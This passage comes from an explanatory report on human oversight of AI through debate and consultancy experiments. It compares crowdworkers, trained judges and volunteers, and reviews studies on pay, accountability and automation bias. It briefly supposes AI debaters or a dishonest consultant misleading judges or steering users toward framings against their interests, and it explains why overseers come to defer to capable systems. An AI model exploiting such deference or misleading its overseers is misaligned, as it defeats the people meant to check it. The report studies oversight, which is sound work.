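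Recchia and colleagues also reanalyzed an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than people or the model did alone. The original explanation was that participants cross-examined the model, but on questions of factual knowledge, those who exchanged more than one message with it were less likely to be right. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people simply answered when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

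Suppose, as an invented example, that a person knows the answers to 20% of a set of two-choice questions and would have to guess the rest, while the model is right on 75% of questions, whether or not the person knows them. Alone, the person scores 60%. By answering the familiar questions and deferring to the model on the others, the person scores 80% (20% plus three quarters of the remaining 80%). This is better than either would score alone, even though the person hasn't evaluated any arguments. If the model later becomes able to answer every question the person can, the benefit disappears, and the person is no better at spotting the model's mistakes.

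Deference could also begin before a judge has seen any answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that even highly trained judges may assume a model is very capable, and ask "why else would they be being paid to evaluate it?" Prolific participants, contractors and developers' staff could all think this, so paid judges may resemble real overseers quite closely in this respect. A high opinion of a model gives a judge a reason to accept a single adviser's recommendation, but no reason to prefer either answer when two copies of the model disagree, so the assumption should matter less in debate.

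### What the researchers claim about real overseers

None of these teams claims to have measured how people oversee AI systems at work, and their claims about future oversight differ in scope. Khan and colleagues argue that debate can help non-experts produce accurate labels for questions beyond their knowledge. That claim applies most directly to contractors who label training data, provided the debaters can quote evidence the judge can trust.

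Michael and colleagues take their judges' accuracy to represent how well debate helps people supervise "under time and resource constraints", because the scoring rule penalized long debates. But the penalty was only a few hundredths of a point on a leaderboard, which is a mild constraint. Michael and colleagues are more cautious about deployed systems, because their judges only had to work out which answer the question's author had marked as correct. A user's question may have no such answer, since the best response can depend on the user's goals, and debaters might persuade the user to accept a framing of the question that goes against the user's interests.

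Carro and colleagues conclude that their results support debate as "a viable path toward scalable human oversight". They say their main limitation is that the setting may not closely represent the situations where such oversight would be needed, because the questions were simple in structure and the gap in ability between the debaters and some of the AI judges was small.

All three teams list limitations: the debaters may not be skilled enough, the questions are of one kind, the judges have weak opinions or none, and the difference in knowledge is artificial. None lists the judges' lack of a stake in the outcome as a limitation. Recchia and colleagues come closest to describing real overseers' circumstances when they worry that people who have already seen a capable system's answer will look for reasons to accept it. They want researchers to test whether an oversight method does better than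 trusting the system, which a comparison with ordinary consultancy cannot show.

| | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 19 university employees, mostly student debaters, who also took turns as debaters | 21 workers from Pareto | 507 members of the public from Prolific, in five conditions |
| Selection | Debating experience or membership of the research team, in most cases | Agreement with other judges and quality of explanations; 9 of 30 dropped | First language, approval rate and attention check; about 690 recruited |
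| Practice and feedback | Correct answer after every session | Training, then five weeks of trial batches; no feedback after training | One debate or consultancy each |
| Pay | Hourly, regardless of score; leaderboard | $35 an hour, regardless of verdict | Average of £10.40 to £19.63 an hour, depending on condition |
| Task | Questions about a hidden story | Questions about a hidden story | Claims about science and technology |
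| Verdicts | 250 with human debaters, 163 with GPT-4 | 953 in the main test | One final verdict each, 92 in the basic debate and 80 in consultancy |
| Accuracy with debate | 84% (human debaters), 78% (GPT-4) | 88% | 57.6%, up from 41.3% |
| Accuracy with consultancy | 74% (human consultants), 80% (GPT-4) | 78% | 48.8%, down from 51.3% |

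## Crowdworkers, trained judges and volunteer experts compared

The platform workers in one debate experiment were right 88% of the time, and the members of the public in another were right 58% of the time. This 30-point gap could have many causes besides the workers' selection and training, because the two groups read different debates, on different subjects, under different rules.

Even experiments that took questions from the same collection of stories are hard to compare, because they selected the questions differently. Michael and colleagues kept only questions that needed more than a sentence or two of context, so that a single quotation would rarely be enough to answer them. Khan and colleagues instead kept questions only if every reader with unlimited time had found the answer unambiguous. Either rule could make judging easier or harder, whoever the judge was.

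To isolate the effect of the judge, researchers have to give the same transcripts to different judges. Khan and colleagues had several language models judge the same debates, and GPT-4-Turbo was the most accurate throughout. They also tested both models and people as judges of debate and consultancy. Models were right 76% of the time with debate and 54% with consultancy, compared with 88% and 78% for people. Debate's lead over consultancy was therefore 22 points with models but only 10 with people.

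People don't differ from one another in the same ways they differ from GPT-4-Turbo. Economists and crowdsourcing researchers have compared groups of people more directly, but on tasks other than debate.

### The same survey for students and the public

Snowberg and Yariv (2021), in *Testing the Waters*, asked whether results from student participants hold for other people. They surveyed almost all the undergraduates at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) on topics including risk-taking, lying, altruism and competitiveness, and paid them $29 on average. They also surveyed about 1,000 people chosen to represent the US population, and workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a platform for small paid tasks. *Beyond the lab* (2021), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, adds that the researchers surveyed a couple of hundred students at the University of British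 Columbia in case Caltech students were unusual.

Snowberg and Yariv found that average behavior differed between groups. Students came closer than the others to the economist's ideal of a rational actor, so the paper treats student behavior as a bound on what other groups do. The correlations between behaviors were similar in every group. For example, if people who took more risks also competed more in one group, the same tended to be true in the others.

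Snowberg illustrates the difference with how people discount the future, which students do less than others. Student data can support a policy that assumes only that people discount the future, but not one that depends on the exact rate. Likewise, in debate experiments, the comparison between procedures may carry over to other people even if the level measured for each procedure doesn't.

The groups outside the university also gave noisier answers, and noise can hide a real difference between procedures. Suppose attentive judges are right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy, but 30% of all verdicts are coin flips. Measured accuracy is then

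debate: 0.7 × 88% + 0.3 × 50% = 76.6%

consultancy: 0.7 × 78% + 0.3 × 50% = 69.6%

Debate's lead has shrunk from ten points to seven, and researchers would need almost three times as many verdicts to detect it as reliably. The lead survives because the random verdicts affect both procedures equally. An experiment with careless judges is therefore more likely to miss a real benefit of debate than to find one that doesn't exist.

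This evidence is indirect, because Snowberg and Yariv measured preferences and habits more than skill at following an argument, and a stable correlation between two behaviors doesn't guarantee that a procedure will have a stable effect. But nearly 100 of the Caltech students took the survey again in a laboratory and their answers hardly changed, which weakens the general suspicion that people behave unnaturally there.

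### Looking for planets with and without pay

A comparison of volunteers and paid workers comes from astronomy. In the Planet Hunters project, volunteers search data from the Kepler space telescope for transits, in which a planet passes in front of its star and blocks a little of the light. A transit appears as a dip in a graph of the star's brightness. To a distant observer, Jupiter would dim the Sun by about 1%, and the Earth by 0.01%.

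Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013), in *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, gave graphs that volunteers had already examined to workers on MTurk. Each graph covered about 35 days, and the worker drew a box around anything that looked like a transit. The researchers used 250 graphs to which astronomers had added artificial transits, so that they knew the right answers, and 750 that had no transits as far as anyone knew. They measured how difficult each transit was to see as

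difficulty = typical jump between neighboring points ÷ relative depth of the dip

At a difficulty of 0.2, the dip is five times as deep as the noise and fairly easy to spot, but at a difficulty of 1 it can be indistinguishable from the noise.

The 356 workers in the main experiment were randomly assigned to one of three pay schemes: 8 cents a minute, about 3 cents a graph, or about 2 cents for every transit they marked. Nobody's pay depended on accuracy. The researchers set the rates so that average earnings would be similar across the schemes, and the averages ranged from $4.80 to $5.58 an hour.

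| | Volunteers | Paid per minute | Paid per graph | Paid per mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marks that were real transits | 65.6% | 71.3% | 66.0% | 63.5% |
| Real transits found | 51.8% | 49.7% | 45.4% | 48.5% |
| Marks per graph | 1.25 | 1.35 | 1.38 | 1.90 |
| Seconds per graph | 50 | 35 | 21 | 28 |

The volunteers found slightly more of the transits than any paid group, but workers paid by the minute made fewer false marks than the volunteers. For false marks, how people were paid mattered more than whether they were paid at all. Flat hourly pay in debate experiments most resembles per-minute pay, which produced the most careful work of the three paid groups. Contractors who earn a fee for each item may work more like the group paid per graph, which was the fastest and missed the most transits.

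As the transits became harder to see, volunteers' accuracy fell less than paid workers' did, which the averages don't show. On the easiest graphs, volunteers got a smaller share of their marks right than workers paid per minute or per graph. On the hardest graphs, they made fewer false marks than workers paid per graph or per mark, and found far more transits than those paid per graph. Two groups of judges could therefore look interchangeable in an oversight experiment with mostly easy cases but differ on the subtle errors that matter most.

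Mao and colleagues warn that the comparison with volunteers is imperfect. The volunteers had a different tutorial and a slightly different way of drawing boxes, and their 50 seconds may include time spent on extra questions. They had probably also seen these graphs among many more without transits, since transits are rare in the real data. That could have made them more reluctant to mark anything. Nobody was trying to deceive either group, so the experiment doesn't show whether volunteers or paid workers are harder to mislead with an argument.

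The paid workers also cared about more than their immediate earnings. Many stopped because they feared their work was poor. Some didn't want the researchers to reject it, which would waste their effort and lower their approval rate, the share of past work that clients had accepted. A low rate shuts a worker out of many later tasks. Others wanted to give the researchers good work. A crowdworker therefore has something to lose from careless work, as long as someone might check it.

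### Why volunteers stay

Volunteers select themselves when they join and again each time they continue. Planet Hunters attracted many people who visited only once, along with a committed group that included amateur astronomers, some of whom wrote their own software to analyze the data. These enthusiasts may explain the volunteers' better results on hard graphs, though the experiment didn't separate them from casual visitors.

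A volunteer project can perform well if its less accurate members do little of the work. Suppose 900 people examine five graphs each and leave, while 100 enthusiasts examine 200 each. The enthusiasts are a tenth of the volunteers but do 82% of the work. If they find 60% of the transits and the others find 40%, the project finds about 56%. If a manager gave everyone the same number of graphs, that figure would fall to 42%.

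Volunteers can leave when the work becomes dull, so more interested volunteers judge the remaining cases. People whose job is to review AI output usually have to keep working when they are bored, and their mistakes still count. Results from volunteers are therefore likely to overestimate how well reviewers perform on long shifts, even if the volunteers know no more about the subject than the reviewers do.

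Volunteers may also want a particular result. People who join a planet search presumably hope to find a planet, but these volunteers marked fewer transits per graph than any paid group, so there is no sign that this hope made them see transits in random noise. The clearest bias appeared among workers paid for each mark. In an AI oversight experiment, however, people who volunteer because they worry about AI might be unusually keen to find faults, and people who enjoy using it might be unusually forgiving.

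Paid workers also self-select, partly based on pay. In Mao and colleagues' pilot, the per-mark rate worked out to about $11 an hour, and some people made more than $30. Word spread on workers' forums, and many people came looking for a well-paid task. After the researchers cut the rates and asked participants not to discuss the study, workers arrived much more slowly. Two experiments on the same platform could attract different people because one pays better.

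### Platforms and answers from language models

Crowdworkers vary widely in reliability. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* compared 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. Some platforms maintain their own panel of participants, while others are marketplaces that combine participants from many sources. The panels gave better data than the marketplaces on nearly every measure. They charged more per person but cost less per usable response.

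The same study found that automated programs made up 11% to 16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. Differences in quality between human respondents mattered several times more than either automated programs or people who used language models for help.

That help can still be very common. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy on MTurk and on Prolific, the platform that Carro and colleagues used. All participants had approval rates above 98%. The researchers recorded copying and pasting, and asked participants whether they had used AI. They suspected 8% of the 50 Prolific participants and 84% of the 49 MTurk participants of using a language model. These cases are unconfirmed, because someone might write an answer in another program and paste it in, but the gap between the platforms would be very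 large even if many of the suspicions were wrong.

The usual checks don't reliably catch participants who use AI. Suspected users took a median of about ten minutes on the survey, compared with six for the others, although the difference could be due to chance. Removing people who finish too quickly, as Carro and colleagues did, would therefore miss many of them. Nobody on Prolific admitted to using AI when asked, even though the survey promised that the answer would not affect their pay.

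If judges in a debate experiment gave the transcript to a chatbot, the experiment would partly measure the chatbot's judgement. This could make debate look more useful, whereas carelessness makes it look less useful. Suppose half of the verdicts came from people as accurate as the human judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and half from models as accurate as its model judges. Accuracy would be 82% with debate and 66% with consultancy, a lead of 16 points instead of the 10 with human judges alone. The effect would be smaller with newer models if they are better at resisting a misleading consultant.

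Model use could also make judges' mistakes more alike. In Xu and Malkin's survey, suspected users' answers were longer, more polished and more similar to one another than other people's. If several judges consult the same model, adding more of them won't correct the model's mistakes. And if an experimenter selects judges for good explanations and agreement with other judges, as Khan and colleagues did, people who copy from the same chatbot might pass easily. Anyone who repeats that method now would need another way to check that judges are reaching their own verdicts.

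Attempts to stop participants from using language models have had mixed results. When Xu and Malkin asked 50 Prolific participants not to use AI, they detected no cases, compared with four in the original survey, but a difference that small could be due to chance. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes earlier work by Veselovsky and colleagues in which up to 24% of participants still used language models after being asked not to. The same paper reports suspicious answers in up to 45% of submissions to one laboratory, including the remark "I don't experience confusion in the same way humans do".

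Blocking copy and paste didn't restore good answers on MTurk. Xu and Malkin estimate that at least 27.5% of participants may still have used a language model, and 29.4% gave answers that were irrelevant or just "yes" or "no". Some people who had relied on a model apparently switched to making no effort.

Careful recruitment may work better than restrictions. In *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026) compared online participants with people in a laboratory and with AI agents, and found high-quality data on some platforms but not others. According to WU Vienna's *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, their work showed that Prolific was comparable to a laboratory, while most MTurk responses showed signs of help from AI. Celebi and colleagues suggest recruiting widely for a first study, then inviting only the people who gave good data to the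 main one. This selection makes an experiment more reliable, but it also makes the judges less like unselected overseers, such as ordinary users of an AI agent.

MTurk closed permanently on September 30, 2026, according to its *FAQs*, so researchers can no longer recruit there, as they did for the planet experiment and Snowberg and Yariv's online sample. The decline in MTurk's data also shows how quickly results about crowdworkers can go out of date. In 2013, its workers were stopping early for fear of submitting bad work, but twelve years later most of those in Xu and Malkin's survey appeared to be using a model to do the work.

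### Subject knowledge and practice in judging

Specialists might judge AI output better than lay people because they know the subject, or because they have more practice in weighing arguments. The students from the New York University debate team had practice but had not read the stories. A radiologist judging a medical debate for the first time would have the knowledge but not the practice. If the radiologist did better than the students on a medical question, comparing their scores would not show how much practice could help either of them.

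Khan and colleagues' results give some idea of how much knowledge helps a judge when practice plays no part. GPT-4-Turbo was right 92.5% of the time when it could read the story and 75.6% when it had only a debate about it. The gap seems to be much smaller for people. In earlier tests of the same kind of question, people who could read the story scored 89%, about the same as Khan and colleagues' human judges scored with debate. Those readers probably would have done better on the clearer questions that Khan and colleagues selected, so debate may not have closed the gap completely.

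But reading one story is much easier than learning a profession. A specialist knows which claims are unusual, which sources are reliable and what somebody has left out. Noticing omissions would help in consultancy, where the most common problem was that judges never obtained the key evidence. It would help less in debate if the opposing debater reliably pointed them out. Specialists might therefore gain less from debate than lay people do, even if they are better judges under both procedures.

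An experiment could separate the effects of subject knowledge and training by giving the same AI arguments to specialists and lay people, some in each group trained in judging debates, and recording each person's verdict before and after reading. Suppose that specialists' accuracy rises from 85% to 90%, trained lay people's from 50% to 75%, and untrained lay people's from 50% to 60%. An organization that wants the fewest errors should choose the specialists, because their final accuracy is highest. But the debate helped the trained lay people most, and their extra 15 points over the untrained group come from training. The specialists could gain at most 15 points, so their small improvement doesn't mean that they judged the debate badly.

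Feedback during training could make practice look more useful than it will be in real oversight. Michael and colleagues showed judges the right answer after every debate to learn how well people could judge at their best with a limited number of trials. They acknowledge that people using debate to supervise a real system may not get this feedback. A reviewer who never learns which verdicts were wrong may grow more confident over the years without becoming more accurate.

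The specialist's advantage should also shrink as AI systems become more capable. Debate's proponents are most interested in questions that no available person can answer alone. On those questions, a specialist might at first know little more about the answer than a lay judge knows about a story they haven't been shown. Paid judges without subject knowledge could then be a better guide to future specialists than to today's specialists reviewing familiar work.

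### Which overseers each group resembles

Crowdworkers most closely resemble the contractors who label training data. MTurk supplied labor for both research and AI projects, as TechRepublic reported in *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026). If contractors consult chatbots when they label data, an experiment that excludes crowdworkers who do the same will overestimate how much human judgement the labels contain. Experiments that include these crowdworkers should record who used a chatbot, because otherwise a developer could mistake one model's approval of another for human oversight.

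Crowdworkers are also a reasonable guide to what ordinary users of AI agents can judge, since neither group consists of specialists, but they are a poor guide to what users will bother to check. A crowdworker's task is to judge the debate, while a user who asks an agent to book a trip wants the trip, and a request for approval delays the booking.

Trained judges like those Khan and colleagues used are closest to people an organization trains specifically to monitor AI systems. They have passed a test, know the procedure and have had time to practice. Staff at AI companies resemble them in some of these respects but know much more about how models fail. Using trained judges to predict the behavior of ordinary users would be too optimistic, because nearly a third of the judges were dropped for giving poor explanations, and a company can't screen its customers that way.

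Volunteers with a serious interest in a subject resemble professionals in their knowledge and their willingness to work on hard cases. They are most like professionals who choose to investigate something strange, and least like those doing routine review, where the cases are repetitive and someone else sets the number. For example, a radiologist with forty scans left to read can't stop at any point, as the planet hunters could.

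## Experiments that vary pay, stakes and accountability

The planet experiment compared ways of paying people, but none of its workers earned more for being right. It therefore can't show whether real overseers would be more accurate because more depends on their verdicts, which is a common objection to using paid judges. Economists and psychologists have tested the effect of stakes more generally by offering people money for correct answers or telling them they will have to justify their decisions. Higher stakes usually make people try harder, but the extra effort often does little to improve their accuracy.

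### When more pay produces better answers

*The Effects of Financial Incentives in Experiments* (Camerer and Hogarth, 1999) reviewed 74 experiments that varied how much people earned for good performance. Most often, the money made no difference to average performance. Camerer and Hogarth explain this by treating thinking as production, which needs both labor (effort) and capital (knowledge and skill). Pay can increase effort immediately, but an experiment that lasts an hour or two gives people little time to learn a new skill. Money should therefore help people who already know how to do a task but aren't trying hard enough.

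In one experiment, Libby and Lipe (1992) asked people to remember 28 safeguards that an accountant might look for when auditing a company. Some people earned a flat $2, while others earned 10 cents for each item they remembered and could win a $5 bonus. Those paid per item worked about three minutes longer and recalled 12.0 items on average, compared with 9.8 for those on the flat fee, since searching your memory for longer can turn up more items. Looking at a list for longer doesn't help much, and when people only had to recognize the items on a list, the incentives raised the average from 15.8 to just 16.3.

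Financial incentives can even reduce accuracy. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) asked people to predict which students had won honors, and gave them a simple formula that was right 70% of the time. People with no financial incentive generally followed the formula and were right 66% of the time, while people who could earn 10 cents a trial tended to abandon it and were right 63% of the time. An overseer whose AI system is usually right could similarly overrule good answers out of conscientiousness. Doing so might still be worthwhile if the overseer also caught a few bad answers that would have done serious harm.

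According to Camerer and Hogarth, a review by Bonner, Young and Hastie (1996) found that pay often helped with detection tasks, such as spotting typing errors, but had essentially no benefit for problem solving. Overseeing an AI system involves both tasks that are mostly detection, such as checking that a quotation matches its source, and problem solving, such as working out whether an experiment supports its conclusion.

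Higher pay also tends to make people's answers less varied, partly by eliminating thoughtless ones. A company that acts on individual verdicts would benefit from fewer terrible ones, even if average accuracy hardly changed.

Camerer and Hogarth counted studies informally, and some of the experiments they reviewed were probably too small to detect a modest benefit from incentives. The experiments were also short. In ordinary life, people with more at stake can take classes, ask for advice or practice, so Camerer and Hogarth think that experiments may understate the effect of incentives there. This is probably the best argument that real overseers would do better than paid judges, but it applies less to the judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, who had already practiced for five weeks. A few of the reviewed experiments suggest that a single session of experience has about as much effect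 as tripling the pay.

### A month's income for a right answer

Most of this earlier research compared small payments with none, or with slightly larger ones. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues could afford much higher stakes in *Cognitive Biases* (2023) because they ran their experiment in Nairobi. The 1,236 participants were students with a median income of about $120 a month. Each answered two questions for a flat fee, then two of a different kind with a bonus on offer. The researchers randomly set the bonus for each session at $1.30, a normal amount for a laboratory, or at $130, more than a month's income.

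The questions were standard tests of common reasoning errors. In one, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 shillings, but it costs 5.

Another question concerns a screening test for breast cancer, which 1% of the women have. The test detects 80% of cancers but also gives a positive result for 9.6% of healthy women. Out of 10,000 women, 80 with cancer and about 950 without it would test positive, so a woman with a positive result has a 7.8% chance of having cancer. People usually guess much higher. Someone who investigates automated alarms about rare failures in an AI system faces the same problem.

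In the card task, a friend claims that every card with an even number on one side is green on the other. The participant sees a 3, an 8, a green card and a brown card, and must choose which to turn over to test the claim. The right choice is the 8 and the brown card. Participants also saw a more familiar version, in which they had to enforce a legal drinking age by choosing which customers in a bar to check.

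| Task | Right answers with $1.30 bonus | Change with $130 bonus | Extra time with $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trick questions, such as the bat and ball | 38% | +10 points | 35% |
| Screening test, in percentages | 11% | −3 points | 47% |
| Screening test, in numbers of people | 25% | +8 points | 52% |
| Cards with numbers and colors | 19% | −5 points | 30% |
| Drinking age in a bar | 59% | +3 points | 28% |

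People spent much longer on every task when offered the large bonus, but only the improvement on the trick questions was statistically significant. The experiment was large enough to rule out gains of more than 3 or 4 points on the two abstract tasks. On the more familiar versions, it could not rule out gains of up to 14 points for the drinking-age task and 18 for the screening-test task.

Enke and colleagues also tested anchoring, the tendency of an irrelevant number to influence an estimate. Participants generated a number from their phone number and year of birth, then answered questions such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. A generated number 60 higher raised estimates by about 29 with the small bonus and about 30 with the large one.

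Changing the problem's setting from cards to customers in a bar raised the success rate by 40 percentage points, while multiplying the bonus by 100 raised it by only 3. Enke and colleagues conclude that people often need the right way of looking at a problem more than extra effort. Across the tasks, an extra minute of thought was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of a right answer.

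The results surprised the 68 experimental economists and Harvard students whom Enke and colleagues had asked to predict them. On average, they had expected the small bonus to improve performance by about 25% and the large one by another 25%.

The Nairobi students could win $130 but could not lose anything. People who could lose their jobs might behave differently. Camerer and Hogarth could not say in 1999 how the effect of losing money compares with the effect of earning it, because university ethics committees object to experiments that make participants pay for mistakes.

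### Having to justify a decision

Accountability can make people more careful, but it can also make them look for the answer someone else wants. *Social and cognitive strategies for coping with accountability* (1989) describes an experiment that tested three predictions. The first is that people who know what their audience thinks, and haven't yet committed themselves, tend to adopt its view. The second is that people who don't know the audience's view think more flexibly and try to anticipate objections. The third is that people who have already taken a position put their effort into defending it.

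If a developer's manager has already said that the release must go out today, approval is the easiest verdict to justify. If the decision will be read by an auditor whose opinion the developer doesn't know, the developer has more reason to consider what could be wrong with the change. If the developer approved an earlier version with the same fault, admitting the fault now means admitting the earlier mistake.

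*Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure* (Wilkins, 2019) reports that Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 research review found accountability usually helped most when people learned of it before deciding and didn't know their audience's views. Tetlock added in an interview with Government Executive (2017) that people must respect the audience and must not feel under pressure to justify what they have already said or done. He warned that "most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

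Wilkins objects that the audience's views are rarely unknown in practice, since employees usually have some idea what their managers want. Paid judges may know less about their audience's views. The judge in the Teena trial had to write down reasons for the verdict and had no way of knowing which answer the researchers believed. If the judge expected anyone to read those reasons, the conditions were close to those Lerner and Tetlock recommend. An employer could partly recreate these conditions by telling overseers in advance that someone outside the product team will review a random sample of their verdicts.

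Careful thought could prevent some of the mistakes that debate judges make. Some of the New York University judges who reached the wrong verdict, for example, had settled on an answer after one round of debate. Wilkins describes an experiment by Tetlock (1983) in which accountable people gave less weight to the information they saw first. A judge who did the same would be less likely to settle on an answer so early.

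### Accountability and automated advice

When advice comes from a machine that is usually right, people often stop checking it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured this tendency, called automation bias, with 80 students in a simplified flight simulator. The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centered while they watched gauges and a map. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the gauges and the map were always right.

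Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same events. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, even though the gauges or the map contradicted them. Overall, though, they responded correctly to more of the 100 events than students without the aid did (88.7 compared with 83.7). Both groups reported similar effort, so students don't seem to have missed events because they were knowingly slacking. Asking people to try harder is therefore less likely to solve the problem.

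Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested whether accountability would reduce these errors. Wilkins reports that it did, both when the automation missed an event and when it gave bad advice. Wilkins found one other relevant experiment, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid’s Reliability Affect Human Performance*, by Shah and Bliss (2017). Fifty-two students tried to identify targets in a simulated combat task, with help from an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the worse aid made more identification errors, but accountability eliminated this difference. Accountable students may have noticed that the aid was unreliable and relied on it less.

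Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of aircraft with computerized cockpits fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Later analysis suggested that it mattered more whether pilots already felt accountable for how they worked with the automation. But this was a correlation, and pilots who are careful for other reasons may also be more likely to feel accountable.

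One explanation for the difference is that pilots already feel responsible in the simulator and students don't, so an experimenter can do little to make pilots feel more responsible. In that case, making paid judges accountable could lead them to behave more like professionals. The experiment with pilots might also have been too small to detect a benefit. In either case, the results with students don't show that an employer can reduce automation bias among experienced staff by telling them they are accountable.

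Wilkins tested whether accountability works when no authority figure is present. Forty people played a game in which they could share resources with an automated partner. Half expected an interview about their decisions afterwards, while the other half were told that nobody was collecting data. The two groups shared different amounts and got different scores. But only the first group believed that someone was recording their decisions, so the difference might have come from being observed rather than from expecting to explain those decisions.

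### When one verdict pays better

Enke and colleagues rewarded only correct answers, but at work people may benefit more from a particular answer than from the correct one. *Do the Right Thing* reports an experiment in which staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasize information that was acceptable to the people they answered to, rather than the most accurate information. Because the participants were professionals discussing a familiar kind of decision, the result is more relevant to overseers than one from an experiment with students would be. But an advertisement has no answer key, so the experiment can't show how many wrong verdicts such pressure would cause.

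The task in the planet experiment had right answers. Compared with pay per minute, pay per mark led to more false marks, and pay per graph led workers to hurry and miss more transits.

Employers who reward speed may get more verdicts of lower quality. Camerer and Hogarth cite a review by Jenkins and colleagues (1998) of 47 studies, 41 of which measured how much work people produced. Most of the studies found that higher pay increased output. Only six measured the quality of the work, and pay had weak effects on it.

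Higher stakes also don't remove an interest in one verdict if they raise the cost of both kinds of mistake equally. Suppose that a faulty code change would cost a company $20,000 and that rejecting a change costs it $2,000 in delays. It should reject a change when

chance of a fault × cost of a fault > cost of rejecting

which means whenever the chance of a fault is above 10%. The developer who decides has different costs. A fault would cost the developer $1,000, but only one fault in four is ever traced to the person who approved it, so the expected cost is $250. Rejecting the change means a late evening, which the developer would pay $100 to avoid. The developer is therefore better off approving any change with less than a 40% chance of a fault. If the developer thinks the chance is 15%, the company would want a rejection but gets an approval.

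Raising all of the developer's costs tenfold would give them a much stronger reason to estimate the risk correctly, but their threshold would still be 40%. Tracing every fault to the person who approved it would lower that threshold to 10%, the same as the company's. Paid judges earn the same whichever answer they choose, so their accuracy can't show what happens when the developer's threshold differs from the company's.

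### Debate judges' mistakes

Higher stakes should reduce errors that come from skimming, misreading or stopping early. But in Khan and colleagues' debates, even perfect attention would have raised accuracy by only about 3 points.

Enke and colleagues' results allow a rough check on this estimate. Very high stakes made people spend about 40% longer on each question. Khan and colleagues' judges spent an average of at least nine minutes, so a 40% increase would have added almost four minutes and, at one percentage point a minute, raised accuracy by about 4 points. The tasks are too different for this to be a real prediction, but neither calculation suggests a large improvement.

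Raising the stakes doesn't help a judge get evidence that is out of reach. If debater A had never mentioned that Eddie talked about isotopes at dinner, a judge with $1,000 at stake would still have seen two plausible accounts of Teena's hike. This limit comes partly from the experiment's design. A programmer who can open the files can respond to higher stakes by checking them more carefully, so stakes could matter more to real overseers than to judges who see only a transcript.

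Shared misconceptions are also likely to persist when stakes are higher. People who are sure that 91 is prime have no reason to spend extra time dividing it by 7. Enke and colleagues found that confidence on the card tasks averaged 6.2 out of 7, although most people got the abstract version wrong, and that higher stakes barely changed how confident people were.

Debate might make extra effort more useful by showing judges where to direct it. The large bonus clearly helped only on the trick questions, whose wrong answers are easy to disprove. For example, if the ball cost 10 shillings, the bat would cost 110, and together they would cost 120 instead of 110. A good debater would point this out, and a careful judge could check it in seconds. In consultancy, a judge with a dishonest adviser would have to think of this check without help. If so, higher stakes should help judges more in debate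 than in consultancy.

Khan and colleagues' analysis of errors suggested that greater care might help consultancy judges more than debate judges, so it is hard to predict whether higher stakes would widen or narrow debate's lead. Researchers could find out by giving the same finished transcripts to judges with flat pay, a small bonus for accuracy or a very large one. Adding judges who earn more if a particular side wins would let the same experiment test both the motivation to be accurate and the motivation to favor one side.

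### Paying for honest confidence

Debate judges often report how confident they are, and a developer might act only on confident verdicts. Paying judges for the right answer doesn't necessarily make these reports honest. Suppose a judge earns $10 multiplied by the probability they assigned to the right answer. A judge who thinks answer A is 70% likely to be right would earn an average of $5.80 by reporting 70%, but $7 by claiming to be certain of A.

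A proper scoring rule is a payment formula that gives people the highest expected payment when they report what they really believe. The logarithmic score on the New York University leaderboard is one example. Another is

payment = $10 × (1 − (1 − *p*)²)

where *p* is the probability that the judge gave to the right answer. The judge who believes A at 70% now does best by saying so:

| Reported confidence in A | Payment if A is right | Payment if A is wrong | Average payment |
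|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.50 | $7.50 | $7.50 |
| 70% | $9.10 | $5.10 | $7.90 |
| 95% | $9.98 | $0.98 | $7.28 |

The rule also rewards further reading, but only slightly. If rereading the debate could make the judge 80% sure of an answer, and that confidence was justified, the average payment would rise by 50 cents to $8.40. For someone who could earn $35 an hour on other work, that would justify less than a minute of rereading. The rule pays less to a judge who sincerely believes the wrong answer, but it doesn't help them correct the mistake.

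It isn't clear how much the money itself contributes. Camerer and Hogarth discuss an experiment by Wright and Aboull-Ezz (1988), in which students estimated probabilities for the test scores, ages and starting salaries of business graduates. Students whose pay depended on a scoring rule had an average error of 0.04, compared with 0.07 for students without an incentive. But the students without an incentive never heard about the scoring rule, so learning how it worked might have helped more than the payment. If so, a leaderboard without money might be enough.

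Camerer and Hogarth point out that contests in which people care only about coming first should in theory encourage risk-taking. On a leaderboard, a judge in tenth place might report 95% instead of an honest 70%, because only a lucky run of extreme answers could put them in first place.

To use any of these rules, an employer also has to know which answer was right, and may never find out on questions that nobody can answer independently. The employer could mix in some cases with known answers and pay only for those, provided that overseers couldn't tell which cases those were.

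Even then, a scoring rule may be too weak to outweigh a personal stake in the verdict. Under the $10 rule, misreporting confidence by 5 percentage points costs an average of 2.5 cents. The company might release a code change only if the developer reports less than a 10% chance of a fault. A developer who thinks the chance is 15% could then report 9% and avoid the late evening, at an average cost of less than 4 cents.

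## Performance in the laboratory compared with performance at work

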